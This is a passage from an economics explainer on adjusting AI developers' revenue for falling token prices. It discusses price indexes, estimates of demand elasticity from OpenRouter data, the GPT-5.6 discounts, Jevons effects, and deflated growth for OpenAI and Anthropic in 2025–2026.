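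2. Compare the price per token with the cost per task on a fixed set of tasks. If they move apart, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra, then either the number of tokens per task or the kinds of token have changed.
3. Look at the dates. A jump in revenue per token in the weeks after a flagship launch, with no change in the prices of older models, suggests that customers moved up. A drop after a cut in cached rates suggests more agents, or just cheaper ones.
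4. Check whether the definition of a token or of revenue changed. A new way of splitting text, or a move from gross to net booking, can produce what looks like a shift in mix.
5. Where marketplaces such as OpenRouter publish usage by model, follow the shares there. They indicate the direction of a shift better than its size, since marketplace customers switch so readily.

### When a company publishes no breakdown

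An analyst without a sales breakdown can still put limits on the price change. A price index for a fixed set of products is a weighted average of their price changes, so it must lie between the largest and the smallest of them. Between July 30 and August 21, 2026, for example, OpenAI cut the combined price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 29 percent, GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, according to the prices in the forum post. The index for the three models therefore fell by between 20 and 80 percent. If their total revenue stayed the same, quality-adjusted volume rose by a factor of between 1.25 and 5.

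That range is too wide to be much use, but information about the product with the most extreme price change narrows it more than information about all the others. Suppose the analyst has good reason to believe that Luna brought in at most a fifth of the family's revenue before the cuts. The largest possible fall in price is then 39 percent, with a fifth of the revenue in Luna and the rest in Sol, and volume rose by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.64.

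For a whole company, the same method works better if the analyst first separates customers who pay by the token from subscribers, since a list-price index applies only to token customers. Anthropic makes this split internally when it calculates its run rate. When a company doesn't publish the split, the analyst can report results for both a high and a low subscription share. The weights should come from a period close to the one studied, because a mix from even a year earlier would leave out Fable and Astra.

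## Estimate how much lower prices raise spending

Dividing revenue by a price index gives the change in quantity, but some of that change is a response to lower prices and is weak evidence that the models improved. The price elasticity of demand measures this response. Nobody has measured it well for AI. Estimates from published data range from zero to almost two, and the highest comes from one model during a three-week discount.

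### From elasticity to revenue

Economists often assume that the elasticity is the same at every price, which gives a simple demand curve:

Q = A × p^(−ε)

Q is the quantity sold, p is the price of a fixed level of capability and ε is the elasticity, written here as a positive number. A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how many companies have adopted AI and how useful they find it. Revenue is then:

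R = p × Q = A × p^(1−ε)

If the price falls tenfold and A stays the same, revenue changes by a factor of 10^(ε−1).

| Elasticity | Quantity after a tenfold price fall | Revenue after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 6.0 times as much | 0.60 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.26 times |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times | 3.2 times |

Small differences in elasticity matter because AI prices fall so far. If prices fell 100-fold, revenue would fall to 0.36 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.78, but rise to 1.6 times at an elasticity of 1.1.

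In logarithms, the formula splits revenue growth into two parts that add up:

change in ln R = change in ln A + (ε − 1) × fall in ln p

Percentage changes give the wrong elasticity when prices change this much. If a price halves and customers use twice as much, their spending stays the same, so the elasticity is one. But dividing the 100 percent rise in use by the 50 percent fall in price gives two. Dividing the logarithms, ln 2 by ln 2, gives the correct value of one.

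### Jevons and coal

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI tokens, recounts William Stanley Jevons's argument that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so people used it more widely. His stronger claim, which *Photons = Tokens* (2026) dates to 1865, was that total use of a resource tends to rise when each unit of output needs less of it.

The stronger claim holds only if the elasticity is above one. If engines become twice as efficient, the price of their work halves. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then want 2.8 times as much work. Each unit of work needs half the coal, so coal use rises by 41 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers want only 1.4 times as much work, and coal use falls by 29 percent. If the price of coal itself hasn't changed, spending on coal changes by the same percentages.

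Resource use and spending move together in this example because the customer gets the whole saving. An AI company can also cut its price by accepting a lower profit margin. Each token then takes as much computing as before, so any extra use raises demand for computing, even if customers spend less in total.

The July 2026 price cuts may have been partly of this kind. OpenAI quantified two of the efficiency gains it credited for the cuts: serving the model cost 20 percent less, and generating tokens became more than 15 percent more efficient. If those gains are separate, together they lower the cost of a token by about 30 percent, but the price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 80 percent. OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't quantify.

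### Switching, timing and shifts in demand

An elasticity measured for one model is a poor estimate of the whole market's elasticity, because most of the response to one seller's price cut can be customers switching from its rivals. Suppose five models compete, and each sells two percent more tokens when it cuts its own price by one percent and 0.3 percent fewer when any one rival does. A seller that halves its price alone sells four times as many tokens and doubles its revenue. If all five halve their prices, each sells only 1.7 times as many tokens, and its revenue falls by 13 percent. Applying the single-model elasticity of two to the whole industry would wrongly predict that revenue doubles.

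The elasticity also depends on how long customers have had to respond. In the first weeks after a price cut, a company can run its existing software more often or send longer requests. Over a year or two, it can build software that would have been too expensive before, so the long-run response is usually larger. With a temporary discount, the short-run response can be larger, since customers may bring forward jobs that could have waited.

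Tokens are also only part of the cost of most work. Suppose a company has a task that needs $1 of tokens and $4 of an employee's time to check the result. A tenfold fall in the token price lowers the cost of the task from $5 to $4.10, or by 18 percent. Even if the number of tasks has an elasticity of 1.5 with respect to their full cost, the company does only 35 percent more of them, and its spending on tokens falls by 87 percent. The elasticity of the number of tasks with respect to the token price is 0.13. It would be much higher for a task that needs no checking.

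Finally, customers may buy more at every price, which economists call a shift of the demand curve. In the formula this is a rise in A. A better model at the same price can cause it, and so can a sales campaign or growing familiarity with AI. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses a scenario model of the economy to explore how much shifts could matter in the long run. Varying the price elasticity changed electricity use by no more than 5 percent in either direction. Assuming that demand for AI responds more strongly to rising incomes increased mid-century electricity use by about 150 percent. These results depend on the ranges the modellers chose to test, so they illustrate the difference between the two effects but don't measure either one.

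### Estimates from hosts that sell the same model

The most careful early estimate, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), compares companies that host the same open-weight model, often at different prices on the same day. The paper uses daily prices and token counts from the public pages of the marketplace OpenRouter. It leaves out closed models, whose hosts charge almost identical prices.

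They regressed the logarithm of each host's daily tokens on the logarithm of its input price, controlling for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it could accept. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, later ran similar regressions on detailed records that OpenRouter licensed to them. The table gives the coefficient on price from each study. A negative coefficient means that hosts with lower prices sell more.

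| What the regression holds constant | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 | −1.17 |
| The model on each date, and each host's usual sales of each model | −1.11 | +0.28 |

The figures in the top row are too small because better models cost more and also sell more, which hides part of the response to price. Holding the model constant removes this problem. The bottom row also adjusts for hosts that always sell more of a model for reasons not in the data. The comparison then uses changes in hosts' prices and hosts entering or leaving the market.

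Demirer and colleagues preferred the estimate of −1.11 and argued that it counts against a Jevons effect in the short run. The estimate is barely above one in magnitude, and it includes switching between hosts of identical products, so the elasticity of the whole market must be smaller. They added that the long run could be different, because firms take time to decide how much to use AI. They also warned that OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from the software.

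Their estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.22 gives a 95 percent interval for the elasticity of about 0.7 to 1.5. If the elasticity applied to the whole market, a tenfold price fall would halve revenue at the low end of that interval and multiply it by 3.5 at the high end.

The estimate also failed to hold up in the licensed data. Borri and colleagues obtained a coefficient of +0.28, which is not statistically different from zero. Its interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.0, which excludes the −1 that an elasticity of one would imply. A positive coefficient would mean that customers buy more when hosts charge more, which is hard to believe. Hosts may raise prices when demand is strong, or posted prices may be a poor measure of what customers pay, which usually pulls an estimated elasticity towards zero. Demirer and colleagues had found from posted prices that the average price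 per token was roughly constant in 2025, but Borri and colleagues found that the price customers actually paid fell by about 30 percent over the same period. Their result removes much of the support for an elasticity just above one, but it doesn't establish that customers ignore price.

### Estimates for groups of models

Closed models, which bring in most of the money, need a different method because their prices rarely change. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) found that changes over time in individual models' prices made up only 0.02 percent of the variation in price between August 2025 and February 2026. The paper therefore combined 53 models into 20 groups by developer and tier, such as one developer's flagship models. Changes over time made up 23 percent of the variation in the groups' average prices.

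Lisk then estimated a model of how customers choose between the groups, in which they switch more easily among closed models, or among open ones, than between the two kinds. Because demand also affects prices, he replaced each group's actual price with one predicted from the number and quality of its competitors. He found an average elasticity of 0.78, which implies that a group's revenue falls when it becomes cheaper.

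Lisk's result depends on his assumption about the size of the total market. Customers who leave OpenRouter's models may go to a supplier outside the marketplace or stop using AI for the task, and he could observe neither, so he set the total market at twice the observed use. When he set it at 1.5 times observed use, the elasticity rose to 1.10, so the assumption determines whether the estimate implies that a price cut raises or lowers revenue. The size of that change is puzzling because, if the market is always the same multiple of observed use, choosing a different multiple shifts every observation equally and should hardly affect the estimated response to price. Lisk's test may have changed something else too.

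Even the elasticity of 0.78 includes switching between groups. In Lisk's model, if every price on the platform fell by one percent, total use would rise by only about 0.11 percent, which is his price coefficient of 0.211 multiplied by the half of the market he assumed to lie outside the platform. Total use may respond more than that, since the calculation depends on an outside market that nobody observed. Still, the calculation shows that a group's elasticity can be very different from the market's.

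Product mix also distorts his average prices. When customers move to a cheaper model in the same group, the regression counts the switch as a price cut.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, also describes overall demand as inelastic and attributes this to a mixture of customers. Businesses with important tasks pay high prices for models they trust, while hobbyists and developers of automated software move to the cheapest model that works. Use of efficient models rose sharply as their prices fell, because people ran longer requests and made more attempts. The average elasticity therefore depends on the mix of customers, and it would probably rise if automated software accounted for more of the market.

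*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher elasticity, 1.42, at which halving the price would raise total revenue by about 34 percent. But this figure is for a simulated market in which the price falls by half at a set moment. It follows from the paper's equations and provides no evidence about how real customers behave.

### New models and new use

Use of a better model may replace use of older models or come from work that people didn't previously do with AI. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) compared token use on OpenRouter before and after three releases in early 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet quickly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of other companies' models didn't visibly change. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, its use rose rapidly without a matching fall in any competitor's. Fradkin read this as an expansion of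 the market. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without a clear fall elsewhere, but its first version was free and limited how much each customer could use.

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the release. A large application might have joined OpenRouter in the same week, or customers might have moved to OpenRouter from Google's own service, which would look like new demand in these data.

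Fradkin and his co-authors extended the comparison later in 2025 and found that total tokens on OpenRouter grew steadily through almost every major release. Only xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 coincided with a visible jump. New models therefore mostly shifted use between models in the short run, while total use grew for other reasons. Some of that growth may have been a delayed response to better models, because companies need months to build software around a new capability.

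Customers respond slowly even to very large price differences between open and closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, and it was back at 25 percent by December. Borri and colleagues found that the share had reached 48 percent by mid-April 2026, but that open models received only 15 percent of customers' spending. The average closed token therefore cost about five times as much as the average open one, and customers still bought slightly more closed tokens.

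Customers may pay for qualities that benchmark scores miss, or they may be wary of open models for reasons such as privacy. Lisk estimates that when one group of models cut its price by one percent, a competing group of the same kind, open or closed, lost about 0.13 percent of its tokens, while a group of the other kind lost less than 0.01 percent. A fall in the price of open models may therefore have little effect on spending by customers who use closed ones.

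### The GPT-5.6 discounts of July and August 2026

Large price cuts on individual closed models are rare, so the discounts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family are unusually useful for estimating how spending responds to price. OpenAI launched Luna (the cheapest), Terra (mid-priced) and Sol (the most expensive) on July 9. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, Luna and Terra were half price on its marketplace from July 27 to August 14. OpenAI also cut its list prices on July 30, and the combined discounts then made Luna 90 percent cheaper than at launch and Terra 60 percent cheaper. Sol stayed at full price, so it serves as a comparison.

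| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price from July 30, compared with launch | 0.10 times | 0.40 times | unchanged |
| Daily tokens, compared with July 8–26 | 13.8 times | 5.6 times | 1.11 times |
| Approximate spending | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.14 | 1.88 | |

Luna's elasticity is ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10, or 1.14, assuming the full 90 percent discount applied for all 19 days. Customers got only 50 percent off for the first three days, so the average price fell by less, and an elasticity of about 1.2 fits both stages. If Luna would also have grown by 11 percent without a discount, as Sol did, the estimate falls to about 1.16. After the same adjustments, Terra's elasticity is between 1.8 and 1.9.

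Customers therefore spent more on both models after the price cuts, a Jevons effect for those two models. But most of the gain came from competitors. Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose 7.1 percentage points, from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Other developers lost 5.3 points, and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9.

Competitors' token use rose slightly even as they lost share, so the question is whether the whole market grew faster than it would have without the discount. OpenRouter reports that OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 percent, which implies that total tokens grew by at most about 14 percent. The marketplace's total had tripled in the 27 weeks of Lisk's data, and at that rate it would have grown by about 12 percent between the two periods with no discount. Most of the extra use of Luna and Terra therefore probably came from users switching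 from other models, although the platform may not have been growing at its winter rate in July.

Some customers may also have switched from other sellers of the same models. Amazon matched OpenAI's list-price cuts on July 30, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). But OpenRouter's half-price offer came on top of those cuts, so a company could halve its bill by sending the same requests to Luna through OpenRouter instead of Amazon. OpenRouter handled only about 2 percent of the world's tokens in the spring, according to Borri and colleagues, so the 7.1 points that Luna and Terra gained equal about 0.14 percent of world use. Even a small number of customers switching from other sellers could account for much of that gain.

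The timing is another problem. Price cuts often come months after a launch, but these came only three weeks after, as Axios notes in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Fradkin found that use of a new model jumps and then settles within a few weeks, so customers may still have been trying out Luna and Terra when the discount started. Sol's growth is an imperfect guide to what they would have done without the discount, because Sol is a much more expensive model for harder tasks.

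OpenRouter's prices for Luna and Terra doubled on August 15, when the half-price offer ended and only OpenAI's list-price cuts remained. At an elasticity of 1.14, doubling the price should have cut token use by 55 percent, but the two models' average daily tokens were 38 percent higher afterward than during the offer. Demand had evidently kept growing for reasons other than price, and some of the growth during the offer probably had the same causes.

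The post-offer figures cover only six days, and the last day may be incomplete. Of the more than 100,000 customers who used Luna or Terra during the offer, about 32 percent were still using them, and 18 percent used them at least as heavily as before. Since total use rose while most customers left, those who stayed must be much larger than average. A few businesses that moved large jobs to Luna in August could explain both results.

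### Why falling prices and rising spending don't prove a Jevons effect

Many writers infer a Jevons effect because AI use and spending have grown as prices have fallen. *Photons = Tokens* cites the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model at roughly a tenth of the usual running cost. By this account, demand then surged because cheaper tokens made new applications affordable, such as bulk document processing and real-time translation.

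Cheaper tokens may well have contributed to this growth, but the sequence of events can't show how much. DeepSeek's release lowered prices and also gave customers a capable model that they could run on their own computers. Other developers were releasing better models in the same months, and more companies were learning to use AI. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) more cautiously describes large price cuts alongside growing use as consistent with a "Jevons-like rebound".

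The same revenue and price data are consistent with almost any elasticity. Suppose an industry's revenue grows fourfold while the price of a fixed level of capability falls tenfold. For each elasticity, the demand formula gives the growth in A that would produce this result.

| Elasticity | Revenue change from the price fall alone | Growth in A needed to reach fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.60 times | 6.6 times |
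| 1 | unchanged | 4 times |
| 1.1 | 1.26 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.6 | 4 times | none |

The price fall explains all the growth only in the last row. In the first row, lower prices reduced revenue by 40 percent, and better models or wider adoption more than made up for it. An analyst who sees only price and revenue can't tell these cases apart, although the difference matters a great deal for judging capability.

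In Fradkin's data, average spending per token fell even though no price changed. Between January and April 2025, OpenRouter's daily tokens rose from around 50 billion to over 250 billion, and daily spending rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000, so average spending per million tokens fell from about $1.70 to $0.80. Fradkin calculated spending for the whole period at April 2025 prices, so the average fell only because customers shifted toward cheaper kinds of token. Treating this fall as a price cut, as is usual, would wrongly imply an elasticity of about 2.1, a strong Jevons effect.

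### Data that would identify the elasticity

The clearest evidence would come from a seller offering different prices to randomly chosen customers. The groups would differ only in price, so the difference in their use would show how customers respond to price. AI companies could easily run such an experiment and may have done so privately. The data would have to cover customers' AI spending with all suppliers, or the experiment would still confuse switching between suppliers with new use.

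Price cuts that reach some customers before others could serve as a substitute. The July 2026 cuts don't help much, because Amazon and OpenAI introduced them on the same day. Cloud providers sometimes charge different prices in different regions, but Demirer and colleagues could see only the price that OpenRouter displayed. With a provider's own records, researchers could compare similar customers in two regions before and after the price fell in one of them. A cut that follows the arrival of more efficient chips is better evidence than one that a seller makes because sales are weak.

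Measuring the long-run elasticity would require permanent price cuts and at least a year or two of records. The records should separate the number of customers from use per customer, since new customers are more likely to have come for reasons unrelated to price. They should measure completed work as well as tokens, because the number of tokens per task changes from one model to the next.

No public source has this kind of data. For now, analysts who want to separate the effects of lower prices and better models should repeat the calculation at several elasticities, such as 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5. Short-run evidence for the whole market suggests a value near the lower end, but the long-run value could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

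## Deflate the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, as You and Bye estimated it, grew from $6.5 billion to $30 billion during 2025, a factor of 4.6. To deflate that growth, an analyst divides it by the change in a price index. If the index starts the year at 1 and ends it at 0.6, deflated growth is 4.6 ÷ 0.6, or 7.7-fold. In log points the division becomes an addition:

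deflated growth = nominal growth + fall in the price index

Nominal revenue grew 4.6-fold, or 1.53 log points, while Zhu's main hedonic price index fell by 0.51 log points a year. Real revenue therefore grew by 2.04 log points, which is again 7.7-fold. The choice of index can change this result by a factor of more than ten.

### Growth in 2025 under each price measure

The matched-model and hedonic rates come from Zhu. Epoch AI puts the annual decline in the fixed-capability price at 13-fold, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts it at five- to tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a slower decline of at least fourfold a year in the computing cost of a fixed workload, a measure that excludes competition between sellers.

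| Price measure | Annual fall in logs | Deflated growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 4.6-fold |
| Matched-model index | 0.07 | 5.0-fold |
| Hedonic index, main estimate | 0.51 | 7.7-fold |
| Hedonic index, highest estimate | 0.89 | 11-fold |
| Computing cost of a fixed workload | 1.4 | 18-fold |
| Fixed-capability price, five- to tenfold | 1.6 to 2.3 | 23- to 46-fold |
| Fixed-capability price, 13-fold | 2.6 | 60-fold |

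The 60-fold figure overstates what customers received. It measures how much service at January 2025's level of capability customers could have bought with their spending a year later, if they had spent it all on the cheapest model that reached that level. The small share of spending that goes to open models suggests that few customers buy this way.

Conversable Economist (2026) uses computers to explain the same problem. The US consumer price measure for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. That didn't mean people paid three quarters less for a computer, because few people in 2018 wanted a machine with 2005 specifications.

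Suppose a company spent $1,000 a month on a leading model in January 2025 and $4,600 a month on its successor a year later, at the same price per token. The company received 4.6 times as many tokens, from a better model. For 60-fold growth to be right, each new token would have to be worth 13 old ones. In Zhu's data, a year's improvement in the average model made its tokens worth about 1.8 times as much.

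The rate of 0.51 has a different problem, because it includes the flat first half of 2026. Deflating by the index's fall of 0.81 between January and December 2025 gives a better figure for that year, 10.4-fold growth instead of 7.7-fold. The index covers one month less than the revenue figures. Extending the fall to twelve months would raise the result to 11.2-fold, but most of the index's movement came in a few steps, so there is no good reason to assume that the missing month had an average share.

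### January to August 2026

Between January and August 2026, the combined run rate rose 3.5-fold, while Zhu's index rose by 0.05. Deflated growth is therefore 3.3-fold, with a range of 2.6 to 4.2 based on the index's interval. Deflating does not increase the growth figure for this period because the quality-adjusted price of the models on sale barely changed.

Nominal revenue growth rose from 4.6-fold in 2025 to an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026, while deflated growth fell from 10.4-fold to about 6.9-fold a year. Customers got more for each dollar as 2025 went on, but on this index, growth in 2026 came mostly from higher spending. The slowdown in deflated growth is likely but not certain, because the interval for the 2026 index allows annual growth of 4.6- to 10.4-fold, and the 2025 figure is also uncertain.

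Prices appear to have fallen for some buyers in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the effective price American businesses pay for AI fell 41 percent, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. If customers of OpenAI and Anthropic saw the same fall, the 1.9-fold rise in the two companies' revenue between the end of March and August would correspond to a 3.2-fold rise in tokens.

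Ramp's figure is an average, so it also falls when businesses buy cheaper models or more cached input. The share of usage going to frontier models, the most capable on sale, dropped from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. If that is a share of tokens, the drop would have lowered the average price by 15 percent if all other tokens were free, and by less otherwise. Frontier models may also have lost share between March and August, which these figures don't cover. Businesses probably paid less per token in 2026 for several reasons, and an index of unweighted list prices captures few of them.

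OpenAI's July 30 price cuts hardly affect the calculation, because they came at the very end of the period Zhu's index covers and the index weights every listing equally.

### Splitting growth into price, tokens and quality

Zhu's decomposition of the hedonic index, into a price rise of 0.07 a year and a quality gain of 0.58, makes it possible to split the growth of 2025 into parts. Growth in tokens is whatever remains of revenue growth after subtracting the price rise:

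- Nominal growth: 1.53 = 0.07 (higher price per token) + 1.46 (more tokens)
- Deflated growth: 2.04 = 1.46 (more tokens) + 0.58 (better tokens)

In ordinary factors, customers bought 4.3 times as many tokens at a price 7 percent higher, and each token was worth 1.8 times as much. The product of 4.3 and 1.8 is the 7.7-fold growth in the table. Quality accounts for a little over a quarter of deflated growth in log points, and the token count for the rest. (The 1.46 here has nothing to do with the 1.46 standard deviations by which average capability rose in Zhu's data.)

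This split is only an illustration, because it assumes that all revenue comes from metered use at list prices, spread evenly over all the models on the market. But subscribers pay a flat fee, large customers get discounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly their own models. The split also uses the annual rates instead of the index's change in 2025.

The token count is probably the weakest part of this estimate. An agent that mostly rereads cached text can cost less than a tenth as much per token as a chatbot using the same model. If customers' move to agents halved the average price they paid in 2025, token use grew 9.2-fold, not 4.3-fold. Many of the extra tokens would have been reread text, so they shouldn't all be multiplied by the same gain in quality.

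According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. As a rough check, this suggests new hardware could support token growth of about fourfold. But the capacity estimate dates from November 2026 and isn't specific to the two companies. It also doesn't account for more efficient models, which can produce more tokens on the same chips.

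### How much growth lower prices could produce

Some of the 4.6-fold growth in revenue may be a response to lower prices. If demand has a constant price elasticity ε and nothing else changes, a price fall multiplies revenue by e^((ε − 1) × fall in log price). The table applies this formula to three measures of the price fall in 2025.

| Elasticity | Hedonic index, annual rate (0.51) | Hedonic index, actual 2025 fall (0.81) | 13-fold fixed-capability fall |
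|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 times | 0.85 times | 0.60 times |
| 1.1 | 1.05 times | 1.08 times | 1.29 times |
| 1.5 | 1.29 times | 1.50 times | 3.6 times |
| Elasticity needed for 4.6 times | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

On the hedonic index, lower prices can't explain most of the growth at any plausible elasticity. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, the fall of 0.81 in log price raises revenue by only half, and other causes must account for the remaining 3.1-fold increase. Explaining all of the growth would take an elasticity of 2.9, far above even the 1.88 estimated for GPT-5.6 Terra during its discount.

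On the measure that shows a 13-fold price drop, an elasticity of 1.6 would explain all the revenue growth. That column deserves less weight, because customers who don't switch to the cheapest model don't pay its price. Combining the fastest price decline with an elasticity estimated from the prices of particular models exaggerates the effect of falling prices on revenue.

Customers switching between suppliers complicate the calculation less for the combined figure than for either company alone, because moves between OpenAI and Anthropic cancel out. Most other rivals had few customers to lose, since You and Bye put the run rate of every other dedicated model developer below $1 billion. The main exception is Google, which sells many other things besides models.

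Lower prices matter more for deflated growth than for revenue. They would have raised volume 1.9-fold in 2025 at a price elasticity of 0.8, and 3.4-fold at 1.5. Dividing the total deflated growth of 10.4-fold by these factors leaves 5.4-fold growth at the lower elasticity and 3.1-fold at the higher from other causes, including better models, wider adoption and new products.

In 2026 the index was flat, so the formula attributes almost none of the growth to price, but it assumes that customers respond at once. Suppose the elasticity is 0.8 in the first months after a price cut and 1.5 after about a year. The delayed response to the price fall of 2025 would then raise revenue in 2026 by a factor of e^(0.7 × 0.81), or 1.8. In log points, that would be almost half of the 3.5-fold growth. Nobody has measured the delay, so this example shows only that earlier price cuts could have a large effect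 even when the index is flat.

### Errors that change the answer

Five errors are easy to make in this calculation, and each leaves a sign that a careful reader can look for.

1. Using a deflator from another period. Applying the average rate of 0.51 to both years gives deflated growth of 7.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 12.5-fold in 2026, an acceleration. The index's own movements give a slowdown. Over the whole eighteen months that the index covers, both methods give about 35-fold, so the error appears only when an analyst splits the period. A reader should check whether the dates of the price index match those of the revenue.

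2. Deflating discounted sales with list prices. Suppose the average discount grew from 10 to 30 percent between January and August 2026. Customers would be paying 22 percent less than list prices suggest, and deflated growth of 3.3-fold should be 4.3-fold. A widening gap between list prices and customers' actual bills, like the one in Ramp's data, is the warning sign, although changes in product mix can cause it too.

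3. Applying a metered index to subscriptions. If the index falls by 0.81, a $20 monthly fee becomes $45 of service in January's prices, whether or not the subscriber's limits or habits changed. OpenAI had $5.5 billion of the combined $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. As an extreme case, treat all of OpenAI's revenue as subscriptions with no deflator and all of Anthropic's as metered. Anthropic's ninefold growth becomes 20-fold, OpenAI's stays at 3.8-fold, and the two together grew 6.3-fold instead of 10.4-fold. The true figure probably lies between them, because subscribers did get better models for their fees.

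4. Adjusting for quality twice. Deflated revenue already includes better quality. An analyst who then multiplies it by the improvement in the models gets 7.7 × 1.8, or about 14-fold. The error shows when the parts don't add up, since price, tokens and quality should sum to deflated growth with each counted once. The same mistake is possible with an index of cost per task, which already allows for longer answers and needs no further correction for them.

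5. Quoting one rate without a range. The 95 percent interval for Zhu's main estimate, 0.11 to 0.89, gives growth in 2025 of anywhere from 5.2- to 11-fold.

Zhu ran fifteen pre-specified versions of the index. Changing the ratio of input to output tokens from 1:1 to 10:1 moves the annual price fall only from 0.44 to 0.57, which raises growth in deflated revenue from 7.2-fold to 8.2-fold. Comparing models only within each provider's own list gives a fall of 0.60, or 8.4-fold growth. Excluding the six suspect benchmarks gives 0.34, or 6.5-fold, with an interval starting at 3.9-fold, below nominal growth. A reasonable estimate is that deflated revenue grew between five- and elevenfold in 2025, most likely towards the upper end because prices fell faster that year than the average rate implies.

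### Published attempts to deflate AI spending

Nobody appears to have published a price-adjusted series for OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. The closest attempt, in the first version of Zhu's paper, used Menlo Ventures' survey of company spending on model APIs. The survey put that spending at $8.4 billion a year in mid-2025, up from $3.5 billion six months earlier. At the time, Zhu's hedonic index fell by 0.63 a year more than the matched-model index, so deflating with the matched-model index would have missed real output worth about $7.4 billion a year. Zhu's revised rates narrow the gap to 0.44 and the missing output to about $4.6 billion. The revised paper drops the calculation because the survey and the price data cover different parts of the market.

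Korinek and McKelvey deflate a much larger total, spending on all AI computing in the United States. They start from electricity use, convert it into hours of work by each type of chip, and multiply by rental prices. Their estimate of nominal spending rises from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing about 2.4-fold a year. They assume that half of it pays for running models and half for training and research, because there is almost no data on the actual split.

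Korinek and McKelvey's price index for running models resembles a fixed-capability price but covers many levels of capability. For each level, it uses the cheapest input price on OpenRouter, and it links the monthly changes with a Fisher formula, the type the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses for GDP. A new level enters the index a month after its first model appears. On this measure, the price per token falls 35-fold a year. Answers also get longer, by about 2.2-fold a year on benchmarks, and adjusting for this reduces the decline to 16-fold.

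Multiplying the 2.4-fold growth in spending by the 16-fold fall in price gives about 39-fold annual growth in the quality-adjusted output of running models. Using Zhu's annual rate instead of Korinek and McKelvey's index gives only fourfold growth, so the choice of deflator changes the estimate for a single year about tenfold. Korinek and McKelvey's index has the same weakness as the 13-fold figure, since it follows the cheapest model at each level whether or not anyone buys it. They acknowledge that users may give simple tasks to models more powerful than the tasks require, and that benchmark gains may not bring matching economic value.

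Another weakness is that the method deflates production spending with sales prices. If sellers cut prices partly by accepting thinner margins, the price index falls faster than the cost of computing, and the method counts the difference as extra output. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins were roughly stable. They deflate spending rather than physical computing capacity, which avoids counting the improvement in chips twice. Physical capacity grew 3.1-fold a year, and multiplying that by the 16-fold price decline would give growth of about 50-fold.

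They also estimate what they call AI GDP, treating data centres and AI laboratories as an island economy that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. In current dollars it grows from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. In 2023 dollars it reaches $31 trillion that year, roughly the size of the US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so a deflated total this far from its base year has little meaning as a value, though deflated growth rates can be informative.

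According to a shorter account of the work, quoted by Conversable Economist, AI is hard to see in GDP partly because revenue "grow[s] only moderately", with prices falling almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises. Moderate growth fits Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of US spending better than it fits the leading developers. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.6-fold in 2025, but still more slowly than quality-adjusted output on any of the price measures above. As an upper limit, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed straight into final goods and services.

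Official statisticians have so far studied the industries that use AI more than the price of AI itself. New Space Economy (2026) summarises three working papers from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, including one from April 2026 by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels on how AI use relates to industries' costs and output prices. Such work could show whether AI makes other products cheaper, but it doesn't supply a price index for deflating an AI developer's revenue.

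Even a perfect index would leave out AI that earns no revenue of its own, because zero divided by any index is still zero. In the Brookings article, Makridis and Brynjolfsson point to free chatbots and to AI features that companies add to existing software without raising its price. Korinek and McKelvey's method counts this use because it starts from the computing the service needs instead of the money customers pay.

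## Judge what adjusted revenue says about capability

Deflated revenue measures the volume of service that customers buy, counting better service as more volume. It therefore rises when more customers use the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each spend $10,000 on a model one year, and 3,000 companies do so the next year at the same price. Nominal and deflated revenue both triple, but the model is no more capable.

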